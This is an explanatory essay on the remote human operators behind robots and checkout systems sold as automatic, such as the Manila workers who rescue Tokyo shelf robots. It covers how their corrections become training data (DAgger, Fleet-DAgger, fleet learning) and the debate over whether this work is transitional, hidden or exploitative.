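# Remote workers behind AI products and the data that trains their replacements

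## Remote workers behind products sold as automatic

Some products that companies sell as automatic depend on remote workers, who briefly take over the controls, settle a question that the software could not, or check a result. In the back rooms of Tokyo convenience stores, for example, robot arms put drinks on the shelves. When an arm drops a can, a worker in an office in Manila's financial district puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to pick it up. The news site Rest of World reported on the office in 2025. According to the extract in Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*, about 60 people there monitor the robots day and night for more than 300 stores.

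A remote operator is a person who steers, guides or checks a product from a distance while it is in use. This work often produces recordings, which engineers can use to train the software to run without the operator.

Other people who keep automatic products running are easier to see. At a self-checkout, the customer scans the goods and a cashier walks over to clear the errors. In *Pseudo-Automation*, Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2025) use the title term for such machines, which pass the cashier's task to an unpaid shopper without automating it. They note that even Amazon's checkout-free Go shops employ staff to fill the shelves and answer questions. All of these people are in the same room as the machine. Because a remote operator is elsewhere, the customer has little chance of noticing the help, and the employer can hire in another country.

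### Three kinds of remote work

The Manila worker in the headset is doing teleoperation, which means directly controlling the machine's movements. Several times a second, the system can record what the cameras show and what the operator's hands do. At ten readings a second, a 30-second rescue produces 300 images, each paired with a hand movement.

In remote assistance the machine keeps control and a person answers a question or approves a choice. Suppose a driverless car stops behind a lorry that may be parked or waiting for a light. The software sends the camera pictures to a person, the person marks the lorry as parked, and the car steers round it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has helpers in the Philippines. *Behind the Curtain*, a Just Tech essay on hidden labour in robotics, reports that Waymo's chief safety officer told the US Senate in early 2026 that they step in when a car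 meets a situation it cannot resolve alone. The record of such a call contains one situation and one answer, with no data on how to steer, because the person never steered the car.

Remote review comes later still, when a person checks or corrects a result, often from a recording. In a checkout-free shop, cameras and sensors track what each customer picks up, and the software charges the customer's account after they leave. A reviewer can replay the video and correct the list of items. The software's list and the reviewer's list together make a training example, and comparing them gives the company a running count of the software's mistakes.

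### Hidden work and training work

Whether customers know about these workers is a separate question from whether the workers' output trains the machine, though people often conflate the two.

The Just Tech essay, whose author spent a year inside a robotics lab, describes a conference speaker asking a humanoid robot for a hug. The robot embraced the speaker, and the audience applauded. An operator just out of view controlled every movement with a headset and a remote control. The trick required hiding the operator, but it did not require recording the movements or training the robot on them.

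Training can also happen openly. Fortune's *This South Korean hotel worker is training a robot* (2026) describes an employee who helps teach a robot to fold banquet napkins about once a month. RLWRLD, the company behind the robot, has a lab in a suite at the Lotte Hotel. At one demonstration, engineers guided the robot as it set out cups at a minibar, and it knocked over a dish. No guest was paying for automatic service, and everyone present could see the engineers guiding the robot.

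The relevant cases are those in which few customers know about the remote work and records of it are used to train the system, as with the shelf robots. Telexistence, the Tokyo company that makes them, has collected extensive data from its operators and is passing it to a San Francisco startup that is building fully autonomous robots, according to Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* (2025). Researchers use the term "pre-automation" for hiring outsourced workers while investing in the technology to replace them.

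The shelf robots' remote operators were little known, but they were not secret. NVIDIA, whose chips the robots use, wrote on its blog that Telexistence keeps remote operators on standby to take manual control. *Robot shelf-stackers replace human workers at FamilyMart stores in Japan*, a Bloomberg report carried by the South China Morning Post at the start of the rollout, described the machines as "largely autonomous", with remote piloting as a fallback. Anyone could have found this out, but a shopper buying a bottle of tea had no reason to look.

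A dispute over Amazon's checkout-free system, Just Walk Out, shows why it helps to distinguish hidden work that runs a product from work that trains its AI. The Information reported in 2024 that a team of roughly 1,000 people in India had manually reviewed about 70% of the system's 2022 transactions. Amazon denied that the system relied on "human reviewers watching from afar" and, as Moradi and colleagues recount, described the work as standard labelling and annotation for AI. But someone who watches a video and corrects a list of items can be both checking a bill and labelling an example. If the system held the customer's bill until the reviewer answered, the reviewer was part of the product, whatever else the company did with the result.

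### Why the recordings are worth having

A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples, so nobody writes a rule for recognising, say, a can of coffee. The program contains very many adjustable values. During training, software feeds it an input, such as a picture of a shelf, compares its output with the right answer, and shifts the values slightly so that the next output is closer. It repeats this many times. The inputs and right answers are the training data.

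Somebody has to supply the answers a model is trained on. For a model that writes text, much of the material already exists, because people have been putting text on the internet for decades. For a robot arm, the right answer is a movement, and there is no comparable collection of recorded arm movements, so a company that wants them must usually pay people to make them.

A robot that stocks drinks quickly gathers examples of ordinary cases, such as an upright can in an empty slot. But a model tends to do well on situations close to its examples and badly on others, and the others are rare. According to NVIDIA, Telexistence estimates that a busy store restocks more than 1,000 drinks a day. If a bottle fell and wedged itself under the rail once in every 10,000 drinks (an invented rate), it would happen about every ten days at one store, which would need nearly three years to gather 100 examples.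 Across 300 busy stores, it would happen about 30 times a day, producing 100 examples in under four days.

Collecting *k* examples of an event that occurs with frequency *p* takes about *k*/*p* attempts. If the event is ten times rarer, the same number of examples takes ten times as many attempts. Many different rare events each need their own examples, so the last few per cent of reliability can take more attempts than all the earlier gains. A lab can stage mishaps, but only those that someone there has thought of.

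Remote operators fix mishaps in working stores, and recordings of their fixes can be used to train the model. The mishaps happen without anyone staging them, and the company already pays the operators to fix them, so recording costs little extra. The recordings also concentrate on cases the model handled badly, which are the ones its training data lacked. This gives a company a reason to put a machine into hundreds of shops before it can work unaided, and to have remote workers assist it in the meantime.

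Such a record, however, covers only the failures that somebody noticed. If a robot puts the wrong drink in a slot and neither the software nor the person watching catches it, there is no correction for the model to learn from.

### From the chess Turk to ghost work

Hiding a person in a machine is an old trick. In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen presented a chess-playing figure, later known as the Turk, at Schönbrunn Palace in Vienna. Before each show he opened the cabinet doors to display the clockwork, while a chess master inside slid out of view on a moving seat. The Turk toured for decades and beat Napoleon. A full explanation of how it worked appeared only in 1857, three years after a fire destroyed it. Mephisto, a chess figure that went on show in London in 1878, was more like the Manila office because its player worked it from another room through mechanical and electrical links. The figure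 sat at an open table with plainly no room for anyone underneath.

Neither machine learned anything from its player. Around 1980, John Kelley, a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, used his own hidden work to build a calendar program that accepted typed English. In the first sessions he sat out of sight and did all of the program's work by hand, while the test users believed that the computer understood them. Session by session, he replaced pieces of that work with code written to handle whatever users had typed so far. The task was narrow enough that after 16 trials the program recognised between 86% and 97% of the input, and Kelley only had to watch. Researchers still call this kind of study a Wizard of Oz experiment.

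Amazon borrowed the older name in 2005 for Mechanical Turk, a website where businesses paid people a few cents at a time for small jobs such as labelling pictures or transcribing audio. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called it "artificial artificial intelligence". The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reports that Amazon's documentation put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries. Swiss researchers found that by 2023 up to 46% of the workers were using AI models to do the tasks. The site closed for good on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). The Next Web adds that the market for labelled data has grown, and that firms such as Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific now recruit the labellers.

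The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri gave this kind of labour its usual name, ghost work. Their book *Ghost Work* (2019) describes people whose judgment keeps apps and websites running while customers credit the software. These workers label data, handle unusual cases and fix errors. In *The Humans Working Behind the AI Curtain* (2017), Gray and Suri described "the paradox of automation's last mile". They argued that as AI improves, it keeps creating temporary markets for new human tasks and then destroying them. The workers they described sat at screens, but with a headset and a robot arm, the same arrangement now extends to jobs that involve lifting things.

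### What remains to be settled

If the paradox is right, each task should pass from people to software, even though new tasks keep appearing. In *No Last Mile*, Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026) doubt that the work is transitional. They model human data work, including auditing and handling exceptions, as a lasting input to production that a company keeps buying for as long as it sells the product. The two accounts lead to different expectations about the human share of a product's work. Companies that record their operators are usually betting that this share will fall.

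It is hard to tell whether human involvement in these products is falling, because it can be counted in several ways. Operators of shelf-stocking robots intervene about 4% of the time, according to Slashdot. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* reports that one operator supervises up to 50 robots. If the 4% refers to minutes, an average of two robots in every 50 need a person at any given moment, one more than a single operator can handle. Perhaps the 4% refers to drinks or tasks instead, or perhaps operators supervise 50 robots only for short periods. If watching counts as work, people are involved all of the time. "96% autonomous" could describe any of these situations.

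A falling share would not tell us what will happen to the operators either. *FamilyMart's "physical AI" robot workers getting chilly reception in Japan* (Master Blaster, 2026) reports that FamilyMart plans to put drink-stocking robots in all of its roughly 16,000 shops from next year. That is about fifty times as many stores as the Manila office covered in 2025, so the office could still be hiring even if each robot needed much less help.

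The people who paid to watch the Turk lost very little by not knowing how it worked. Disclosure matters more to a shopper whose video a stranger replays, or to an investor paying for a business that supposedly runs without staff. It also matters to the operators, because the data they produce may end up with a company they have never worked for.

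## How an operator's work becomes training data

When an operator in Manila picks up a fallen can, engineers must turn the recording into training data before other robots can use it. Several robotics groups have published their methods, and the main steps are similar.

### One turn of the loop

A trained model, which roboticists call a policy, controls the robot first. It takes in camera images and the positions of the robot's joints and outputs the next short burst of movements. Many recent policies, called vision-language-action models, also take a written instruction, such as which item to restock.

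An operator watching a robot decides when to step in. *Q-OIL* (2026), which analyses how real people correct robots, finds that they do so when the robot's progress stalls. One person cannot watch fifty robots closely, so larger fleets need software that alerts an operator. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes a method called ThriftyDAgger, which requests help when a situation is unfamiliar or the estimated risk of failure is high.

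Operators' past takeovers can also train the alert. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built from the five recorded instants before each takeover. It fired in all ten of the unassisted test runs. A detector built from moments during the takeovers fired in none, because by then the operator had already changed the scene. On a task where the robot had to push a marker into a narrow groove, the first detector caught only 17 of 36 takeovers in recordings that were not used to build it.

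The operator takes control, fixes the problem and hands control back. The log records the images and movements, whether the person or the policy was in control in each frame, and whether the attempt succeeded.

Most of a day's log shows a robot doing what it could already do, so engineers choose what to train on and how heavily each part counts. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong et al., 2026) trains the policy only on the human-controlled frames of successful attempts. The rest of the log, including failures, goes to a second model that scores the movements the policy proposes. The policy did worse when it was also trained on the robot's own successes. *SOP* (2026), a training system from the robot maker AgiBot, mixes new recordings with old demonstrations, in which a person does the whole task. It shifts the mix towards whichever kind the model currently handles worse, while keeping the share of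 new recordings between 20% and 80%.

Finally, engineers retrain the model and send it to the robots. In AgiBot's system, a central computer retrains the model continuously, and each new version reaches the robots within seconds or tens of seconds. A robot switches versions only between attempts. Other groups collect a batch of data, then retrain and redeploy. This is slower, but the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that it lets engineers check on a real robot that the new version is better. Either way, one operator's fix can change how every robot in the fleet behaves.

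### Why copying alone goes wrong

The simplest way to train a model on an operator's work is plain imitation learning. A person does the task many times by teleoperation, and engineers train the model to choose the action that the person chose in the same situation.

The weakness of training a model on these recordings is that a competent operator seldom gets into trouble, so they contain few examples of it. If the model lets a bottle tilt slightly too far, which the operator never did, the resulting image is unlike anything in its training data. The model is then more likely to make a second mistake, which takes it further from the situations it was trained on.

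*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives this problem a mathematical form. Let *e* be the chance, at each step, that the model chooses differently from the person, measured in the situations that the person's own behaviour leads to. Over a task of *T* steps, the model is guaranteed to make at most *eT*² more mistakes than the person. The bound is *eT*² rather than *eT* because a slip at any of the *T* steps can lead to mistakes at every step after it.

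With an error rate of one in a hundred, *e* = 0.01, and a task of *T* = 100 steps, the hopeful estimate is 0.01 × 100 = 1 mistake. The bound is 0.01 × 100 × 100 = 100 mistakes, which guarantees nothing because 100 steps can't contain more than 100 mistakes. It does not predict that the robot will fail at every step. To show how bad things can get, Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program uses each output as its next input, so one mistake carries forward until another cancels it. With the same *e* and *T*, their formula for that example gives about 29 mistakes.

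DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is a training method that covers the situations a model gets into through its own mistakes. Engineers train a first model on demonstrations and let it run. An expert then marks what they would have done in each situation the model reached. The engineers add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat, keeping the version that does best in testing.

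This procedure lowers the bound on extra mistakes to roughly *ueT*, where *u* is the most extra mistakes that one wrong action can lead to if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can put things right almost at once, *u* is about 1 and the bound in the example is about 1 mistake instead of 100. If recovery takes five steps, the bound is about 5. If the bottle smashes, nobody can recover, so *u* can be as large as *T* and the bound rises back to *eT*². The error rate *e* now also covers the messier situations that the machine reaches by itself, where it may well be higher than 0.01.

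DAgger requires an expert to mark the right movement at every instant while the robot carries on doing something else. This is hard to do with a joystick, and real operators rarely do it. Most robotics groups use a variant called HG-DAgger, in which a person watches the robot, takes over when it is about to fail, and provides corrections only for those stretches. DAgger's mathematical guarantee does not fully carry over to this variant, which may be one reason later groups stopped relying on corrections alone.

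### Sharing a few operators among many robots

DAgger assumes one expert per machine. A company that wants to save labour needs each operator to look after many machines, so it also needs a way to decide which robot gets help first. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem with *N* robots running the same policy and a much smaller number *M* of remote operators, each of whom can help one robot at a time.

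At every time step, software gives each robot a priority score and sends any free operator to the robot with the highest score. An operator who starts helping must stay for a minimum time, which stops operators from switching rapidly between robots. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even when an operator is free.

Hoque and colleagues propose a rule called C.U.R., for constraint, uncertainty and risk, that sets the order in which robots get human help. It sends people first to robots that can no longer move, such as one that has fallen over, then to robots whose policy is uncertain, and last to robots that a separate model predicts will soon get stuck. The software measures uncertainty by training several copies of the policy on different parts of the data and checking how far they disagree. During an opening period, the rule leaves fallen robots where they are and gives all the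 operators' time to teleoperation, because standing a robot up again adds nothing to the training data and a poorly trained robot will soon fall over again.

To compare rules, they define a "return on human effort":

return on human effort = (*M* / *N*) × total reward ÷ (1 + total helping time)

In the experiments, a completed task earns one point of reward, and a unit of helping time is 100 time steps. The formula adds 1 to the helping time to avoid dividing by zero when nobody helps. Suppose 10 people look after 100 robots, which complete 2,000 tasks with 500 units of help. The return is (10 ÷ 100) × 2,000 ÷ (500 + 1), or about 0.4. If the policy learns enough to complete the same tasks with 250 units, the return rises to about 0.8.

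The formula counts only the time that people spend helping, so it leaves out the time operators spend waiting for an alert, which the employer still pays for. Because *M* is in the numerator, hiring ten more people who never touched a robot would double the score. The formula can therefore be used to compare rules for the same crew but not to decide how large the crew should be.

In simulation, Hoque and colleagues ran 100 robots with 10 supervisors for 10,000 time steps on each of three tasks: a humanoid walking, a four-legged robot walking, and a robot hand turning a cube. Robots completed each task more often under the C.U.R. rule than under any rival rule, and the return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high. But the supervisors were fully trained programs, which respond consistently and never get tired.

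The physical test was much smaller. Two people looked after four robot arms, each pushing a small cube to a target, and a remote operator chose one of four pushes on a keyboard over the internet. C.U.R. again performed best, but only by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest this is partly because several pushes are often equally good and people choose among them arbitrarily. Copies of a model trained on those choices disagree even when nothing is wrong, so their disagreement is a poor reason to call for help. The researchers' model assumes that a person can switch to another robot and understand its situation instantly.

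### What a few hours of corrections can do

In AgiBot's tests, corrections improved a robot policy more than further demonstrations did. Its engineers started with a policy trained on half of their pre-training data. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised its success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%. In a separate trial, the robots worked for three hours while people corrected them and the policy kept retraining, and the rate rose from 57.1% to 80.0%. More than one robot was running, but the fleet has only ten, so the trial used at most 30 robot-hours. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* reports a similar pattern in clothes folding, where extra expert data brought diminishing returns while corrections at the points of failure kept helping.

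Ankile and colleagues offer an explanation. One of their policies succeeded 86% of the time, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. An operator who supervises attempts spread evenly across starting positions therefore mostly watches the robot succeed. In their method, Mulligan, the operator puts the objects back where the robot failed and works from there, then uses the remaining attempts for positions that nobody has tried. Combined with the second model that scores movements, Mulligan achieved final success rates 10 to 34 percentage points higher than HG-DAgger on three real tasks. However, an operator in another country cannot put a bottle back where it was before it fell, so a company that uses remote operators could not copy the method exactly.

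Larger fleets collect corrections faster. In AgiBot's grocery tests, one robot needed 174 minutes to reach an 80% success rate, two needed 127, and four needed 72. The tests used at most four robots, so they cannot show whether the gain continues with hundreds.

Much recent work combines corrections with other training data. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose robot models. The company trains a second model to estimate how far the robot is from finishing its task. Software then marks each recorded movement as positive or negative, depending on how much closer it brought the robot to finishing, according to that model. The policy trains on all the recordings and their marks, and in use the engineers ask it for positive movements. A person's correction always gets a positive mark, whatever the estimate.

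Each round of training on cardboard box assembly used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 in which an operator stepped in. Output per hour fell after the first round and had doubled after the second. On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, the full method more than doubled output per hour and roughly halved the failure rate compared with training on demonstrations. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies a version of the same method to humanoid robots in shops.

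The same experiments also suggest that operators may not need to keep steering. For folding T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues used only unassisted attempts that people had marked as successes or failures, with no corrections. Output per hour still rose by 50% over two rounds.

Experiments on AgiBot's robots conflict on this point. In *SOP*, learning from corrections beat the Physical Intelligence method and reached success rates of 94% to 98% on restocking, laundry and boxes. A few months later, in *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 robots for four hours on eight tasks with a method that also learns from failed attempts. On long jobs such as brewing tea, it scored 0.91 out of 1, against 0.73 for HG-DAgger. They argue that copying suffers from compounding errors on long tasks. Task length can't fully explain the conflict, because folding a shirt in *SOP*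 could take up to 500 seconds. The two experiments used different tasks and different versions of the competing methods, so it remains unclear which method is better.

There is less evidence from outside the lab. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts from two customers whose robots do paid work with remote staff on call. Weave, which folds laundry, found that including its own recordings in the model's early training halved the number of interventions per load. Ultra, which packs online orders, says its remote team steps in when the model has trouble, which keeps producing data for the next version. Both accounts are self-reported, and Weave's does not separate the effect of operators' interventions from that of its other recordings.

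### Choices and labels

A remote assistant's answer, such as marking a lorry as parked, can train only the part of the software that judges what the lorry is doing. Some robots use models that can learn from this kind of answer, with one part choosing the next subtask, such as picking up the coffee cup, and another turning it into movements. *ESI* (2026) cites Yell At Your Robot, a system in which people's spoken corrections improve the part that chooses the subtask. The data for training the movements has to come from another source.

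Remote review produces training labels whose usefulness depends on the product. A checkout-free shop outputs a list of items, so a corrected list is a complete right answer. A wrong bill does not change what the cameras see afterwards, so mistakes do not build up from one customer to the next. Training a model simply to copy the reviewers' answers therefore suits this job much better than it suits a robot arm, whose mistakes affect what it sees next.

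A reviewer usually marks only whether a robot's attempt succeeded. At 30 commands a second, a five-minute attempt contains 9,000 commands, and the mark "failed" does not show which one caused the trouble. Amin and colleagues therefore need a model that estimates progress during the attempt, using the final result to judge thousands of individual movements. The model needs many attempts to do this, whereas a teleoperator could have shown the right movement in one.

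### Clumsy hands and bad timing

Rudin (2026), in *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development*, argues that operators using headsets cannot feel what they touch or judge depth reliably, so they move slowly and overcorrect, and the robot learns from recordings of someone struggling with a controller. Rudin runs Flexion, which develops a competing approach based on simulation, and so has a commercial interest in the argument.

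But research groups that do use operators' corrections report similar problems. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots with dexterous hands, finds that takeovers include misaligned movements and periods when the operator is still adjusting. *BEE* (2026) finds that corrections are reliable along some dimensions of a movement and variable along others, and its method keeps the model close to the operator's movements only where the corrections are consistent. Amin and colleagues add that even experts cannot give corrections of consistent quality or teach a robot to work faster.

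Singh and colleagues tested how much of an operator's correction a robot should copy. The original policy succeeded in 12 of 36 attempts, split evenly across three precision tasks. After training to copy the operators' adjustments, it succeeded in 11. A third version learned from the corrections only when to adjust and in which directions, then found the exact adjustment by trial and error. It succeeded in 27. The trials were few, but on these tasks the useful part of the operators' work was the information about where and when the policy went wrong.

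Timing can spoil a record too. An operator who steps in early protects the customer but prevents a failure that the model needed in its training data. If a wobbling can would have settled, the log wrongly implies that the robot needed help. If the can would have fallen, the log contains no fall, and a model that estimates the risk of failure trains on an attempt that ended well. Presto, which sells automated ordering to drive-through restaurants, has complained that its agents stepped in too early. In each round, Ankile and colleagues avoid the problem by running 50 attempts in which nobody may step in. A lab can accept some breakages during those attempts, but a shop with customers in it would rather have the operator act early.

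If an operator steps in only after the robot has dropped an object, and picks it up, the recording teaches the robot to pick up dropped objects but not to carry one without dropping it. In such cases Ankile and colleagues have the operator finish fixing the mistake, put everything back and demonstrate the whole task from the start. This doubles the work, so they do it only for large mistakes, not when the robot just needed a nudge.

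### Training without operators

Operators' data is also scarce. Rudin estimates that teleoperation datasets are less than a hundred-thousandth the size of those used to train today's language and vision models. They grow only as fast as people can work. Engineers have therefore looked for other sources of data.

Robot models can also learn from video of people doing jobs with their own hands, and companies already film workers for this purpose, including factory workers in India. The people filmed can feel what they hold, and nobody needs to buy a robot. But the video does not record what a robot's joints should do, so a model has to learn how a hand's movements correspond to a gripper's. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that this ability emerges as robot models grow. Handheld grippers are a compromise between video and teleoperation, since a person wears or holds a copy of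 the robot's gripper while doing the task. The clothes-folding data mentioned earlier comes from a collection that combines 532 hours of teleoperation with about 1,000 hours of work with such grippers.

Another source is simulation combined with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward when it succeeds, and gradually favours what worked. Simulated robots break nothing and restart instantly, and thousands can practise at once. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes DexFlywheel, a system that starts from a single human demonstration. Its policies succeeded in 81.9% of tests in settings not used in training, and also worked on physical robots. Simulation still has to match the physical world, and *Physical AI* concludes that simulated outcomes cannot replace physical measurements.

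Reinforcement learning also performs poorly when starting conditions vary. In a simulated test by Ankile and colleagues, one such method succeeded 84% of the time when objects started in nearly the same place, but never when they could start anywhere in a wide area. A related method that added human interventions succeeded 94% of the time in the first case and 2% in the second.

The most direct alternative to operators' corrections is the robots' own experience. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robots that pool their recordings. When a robot fails, software takes the last few seconds before the failure and searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. The policy then trains more heavily on what the successful robots did in those moments. On a phone-packaging task, this raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3% with no new corrections from people.

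People had brought the robots to the 79.2% with demonstrations and then corrections. After that, they no longer steered the robots, but they still marked each attempt as a success or a failure and set out the objects for the next one.

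## Three views of what the operators are for

The engineers who build such systems usually see the work still left to people, such as judging the phone-packaging robots' attempts, as the next thing to automate. Sceptics such as the sociologist Antonio Casilli expect that some work will always be left for people. Labour critics such as the sociologist Janet Vertesi suspect companies of hiring people for jobs they are preparing to automate, and ask what those people gain from it.

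### A safety net that also teaches

The builders argue that a robot needs remote operators before it can work independently. Copying demonstrations doesn't prepare a robot for its own mistakes, and a robot that still makes them can't work in a shop unless somebody is ready to step in. A company that refused to use remote operators would have to finish developing its robot in a lab.

This view is common among roboticists. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* calls the practice human-in-the-loop enhancement and lists several systems that work this way. One of them, IntervenGen, generates many artificial corrections from a few human ones. *ROVE* cites earlier research in which the same human help both rescues the robot and improves its policy. So people who build AI systems would see nothing odd in Amazon's description of its reviewers in India as people doing standard labelling.

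*Training in Deployment* (2026) combines putting a robot to work with training it. Engineers first train the robot on the task, then keep updating its policy while it works, using both the operators' takeovers and the robot's own attempts. The updated policy did better without help than the starting policy, and better than one trained on a matching amount of extra demonstrations.

Builders also expect robots to need less human help over time. *ARMADA* (2025), which describes a system for supervising several robots at once, tests this. Over two rounds of retraining, the system's intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for an earlier system called Sirius. ARMADA needed more help than Sirius at the start, so it had more room to improve. The paper concludes that the same people could supervise more robots, which is a more modest hope than doing without operators.

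Larger fleets also produce better policies. In the phone-packaging experiment in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a policy that learned from the pooled experience of four robots succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 87% for 16 robots and 98% for 96. Few labs can afford 96 robots, but a company with paying customers may be able to deploy far more.

Even supervision may not need people for long. *REVOLVE* (2026) describes a system that uses a model that interprets camera images to monitor the robot and trigger corrections. Over 400 attempts, it needed about eight minutes of human time instead of 160. Collecting 400 training examples took half an hour instead of nearly nine hours. After five updates, the policy succeeded 58.5% of the time, compared with 45% for one trained with human operators.

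In that experiment, human time fell by about 95% because another machine had taken over the watching, even though the policy still failed four times in ten. A fall in human effort therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the policy has become reliable. *Physical AI* adds that a team that keeps accepting whichever version passes its tests gradually fits the policy to those tests, so it has to refresh them. All these figures come from experiments on set tasks. They make it plausible that a system needs less human help as it learns, but none of the experiments followed a product on sale from one year to the next.

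### The last mile keeps moving

Sceptics think the same arrangement passes work from one group of people to another. The writer and filmmaker Astra Taylor coined the word "fauxtomation" in "The Automation Charade", a 2018 essay for Logic's *Failure* issue. Pioneer Works' *The New Mechanical Turks* quotes a definition in which fauxtomation "renders invisible human labor" so that machines look smarter than they are. A passage posted online as *from "The Automation Charade"* (2023) gives social media as an example. Users assume that software keeps beheadings out of their feeds, but hundreds of thousands of moderators, many of them in the Philippines and India, watch the videos and tag them. Taylor doubts that mass automation is near and asks who gains when everyone believes it is.

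Casilli (2025), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that every job includes both conspicuous and inconspicuous work. A lawyer appears before a judge, but also files papers. Casilli objects that forecasts of job losses, such as the famous estimate that 47% of American employment was at risk, count only the tasks that somebody can identify and write into software. When a company automates those tasks, the unglamorous ones that remain go to somebody else, usually out of sight. In a convenience store, everyone can see that the job includes stocking shelves, but few would think to list noticing that a bottle has wedged under the rail. A robot took over the stocking, and remote operators in Manila took over spotting the wedged bottles.

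In *Waiting for Robots*, Casilli argues that "humans steal the jobs of robots." According to the review he reposts in *Review of My Book “Waiting for Robots” in the MIT Technology Review*, he worries less that machines will replace white-collar workers than that lower-paid or unpaid people will. His example of unpaid work is reCAPTCHA, which asks web users to prove they are human by picking out objects in pictures. Google has used the answers to improve Waymo's driverless cars.

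Casilli argues that the exceptions won't run out because models learn from past data while the world keeps changing, so a company that automates more tasks needs more fresh data from people. He calls this Sisyphean. Some of his evidence is out of date. He borrows an example from 2020 in which a language model handles the natural logarithm of π better than the question of how many feet fit in a shoe, and current models can answer both. But his argument about change doesn't depend on that example, since a drinks company can redesign its bottle however good the robot is today.

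Gray and Suri studied people doing this work. Afflictor's *This Blend Of AI And Humans…Isn’t Going Away Anytime Soon* excerpts their 2017 article, which describes Kala, a mother of two in Bangalore who spends hours every week reviewing questionable content. Sometimes her labels train a filter, and at other times she decides on the spot whether a post stays up. She is both safety net and teacher, as the builders describe, but Gray and Suri doubt that work like hers is only temporary. In their book, as quoted in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), they say only that we cannot be sure the last mile "will ever be completed", though they do hold that the desire to eliminate human labour "always generates new tasks for humans".

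An economic version of the argument needs no claim about what machines can't learn. Suppose, with invented figures, that one kind of jam happens 1,000 times a year across a chain's shops, an operator clears it for 50 cents, and training the robot to cope alone would cost $50,000. The operator costs $500 a year, so the training would take a century to pay for itself. With a hundred times as many shops, it would take one year. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* makes the general point that the upfront cost of AI is so high that companies struggle to break even unless they spread it over very wide use.

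Wages matter as much as scale. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of online freelancing in Kenya, concludes that low pay holds automation back because the gains don't cover the initial costs and the risk of errors. One freelancer it quotes, Sierra, was grateful that her American employer found her another role as it automated, but frustrated by the gap in pay and benefits that made her attractive to hire. Low pay explains only a delay, though, because her employer would lose this reason to keep her if the software got cheaper or wages rose.

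Other sceptics treat inequality as part of how AI works. The Berkman Klein Center's *Artificial intelligence as heteromation* (2025) reports David Nemer and André Sobral's argument that hidden labour "does not merely supplement automation; it animates it". *Making Data* (2024) describes a scheme by Paola Tubaro and her co-authors that sorts the people behind AI by whether they prepare its data, verify its output or imitate it, though an operator in a headset could do all three in one shift.

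### Teaching a replacement for an hourly wage

In *Pre-Automation* (2020), Vertesi, Goldstein and colleagues study companies that they believe planned to replace their workers from the start. Late in 2014, Amazon opened a two-hour delivery service from a Manhattan warehouse and took on people who only had to be willing to walk. In the same few months, it filed for 30 more patents on delivery drones. Uber hired fifty self-driving car researchers from Carnegie Mellon University in early 2015, and by 2017 more than 40% of its patents concerned self-driving cars.

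They say the companies want to control the market. A ride-hailing company has trouble keeping its lead because drivers can switch to a rival's app at any time, a problem it wouldn't have with cars it owned. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, called winning the race to driverless cars "existential" for the business. Until the cars are ready, the drivers get customers used to the service, buy vehicles that the company expects to become useless to it, and give the system a full-scale trial run that yields data on routes, obstacles and timings.

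Vertesi and colleagues wrote about workers whom every customer could see, but their argument also applies to remote operators, and in one respect it is stronger. Amazon's drivers often logged the step the app recommended while doing the job their own way, so the company's records missed some of what they knew. A teleoperator's headset and joysticks record the actual movements. The operator earns the same hourly wage whether the recording improves one robot or every robot in 300 shops. The company keeps the recording, can pass it on, as Telexistence is doing, and can still use it after the operator has left. The argument is weaker in another respect, because an operator in an office doesn't have to buy the robot.

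Workers may also have spent money and effort learning the skill, which the price of a task does not reflect. For *Ghostcrafting AI*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) spent eight months among online platform workers in Bangladesh, who rented computers in cyber-cafés and followed tutorials in languages they barely knew.

A builder could answer that employers normally own what their staff produce, and that the wage pays for it. But the staff may not know what they are selling. Vertesi and colleagues interviewed 41 drivers, about half working for Amazon and the rest for Uber or Lyft, and asked whether they worried about self-driving cars. Most answered as if they were thinking of buying one. Only two connected the cars with a company's plan to replace drivers. The drivers did know that the app was collecting data on them. Diana Enríquez, a co-author, told Hendrix (2021), in *Algorithms and the Plight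 of the Gig Worker*, that many preferred this to a manager watching them closely.

The evidence for the companies' intentions comes from patents, hiring, acquisitions and public statements, not internal documents, and Vertesi and colleagues call it suggestive. The plans also met setbacks in late 2020, when Amazon outsourced its drone development and Uber sold its self-driving unit but kept a stake.

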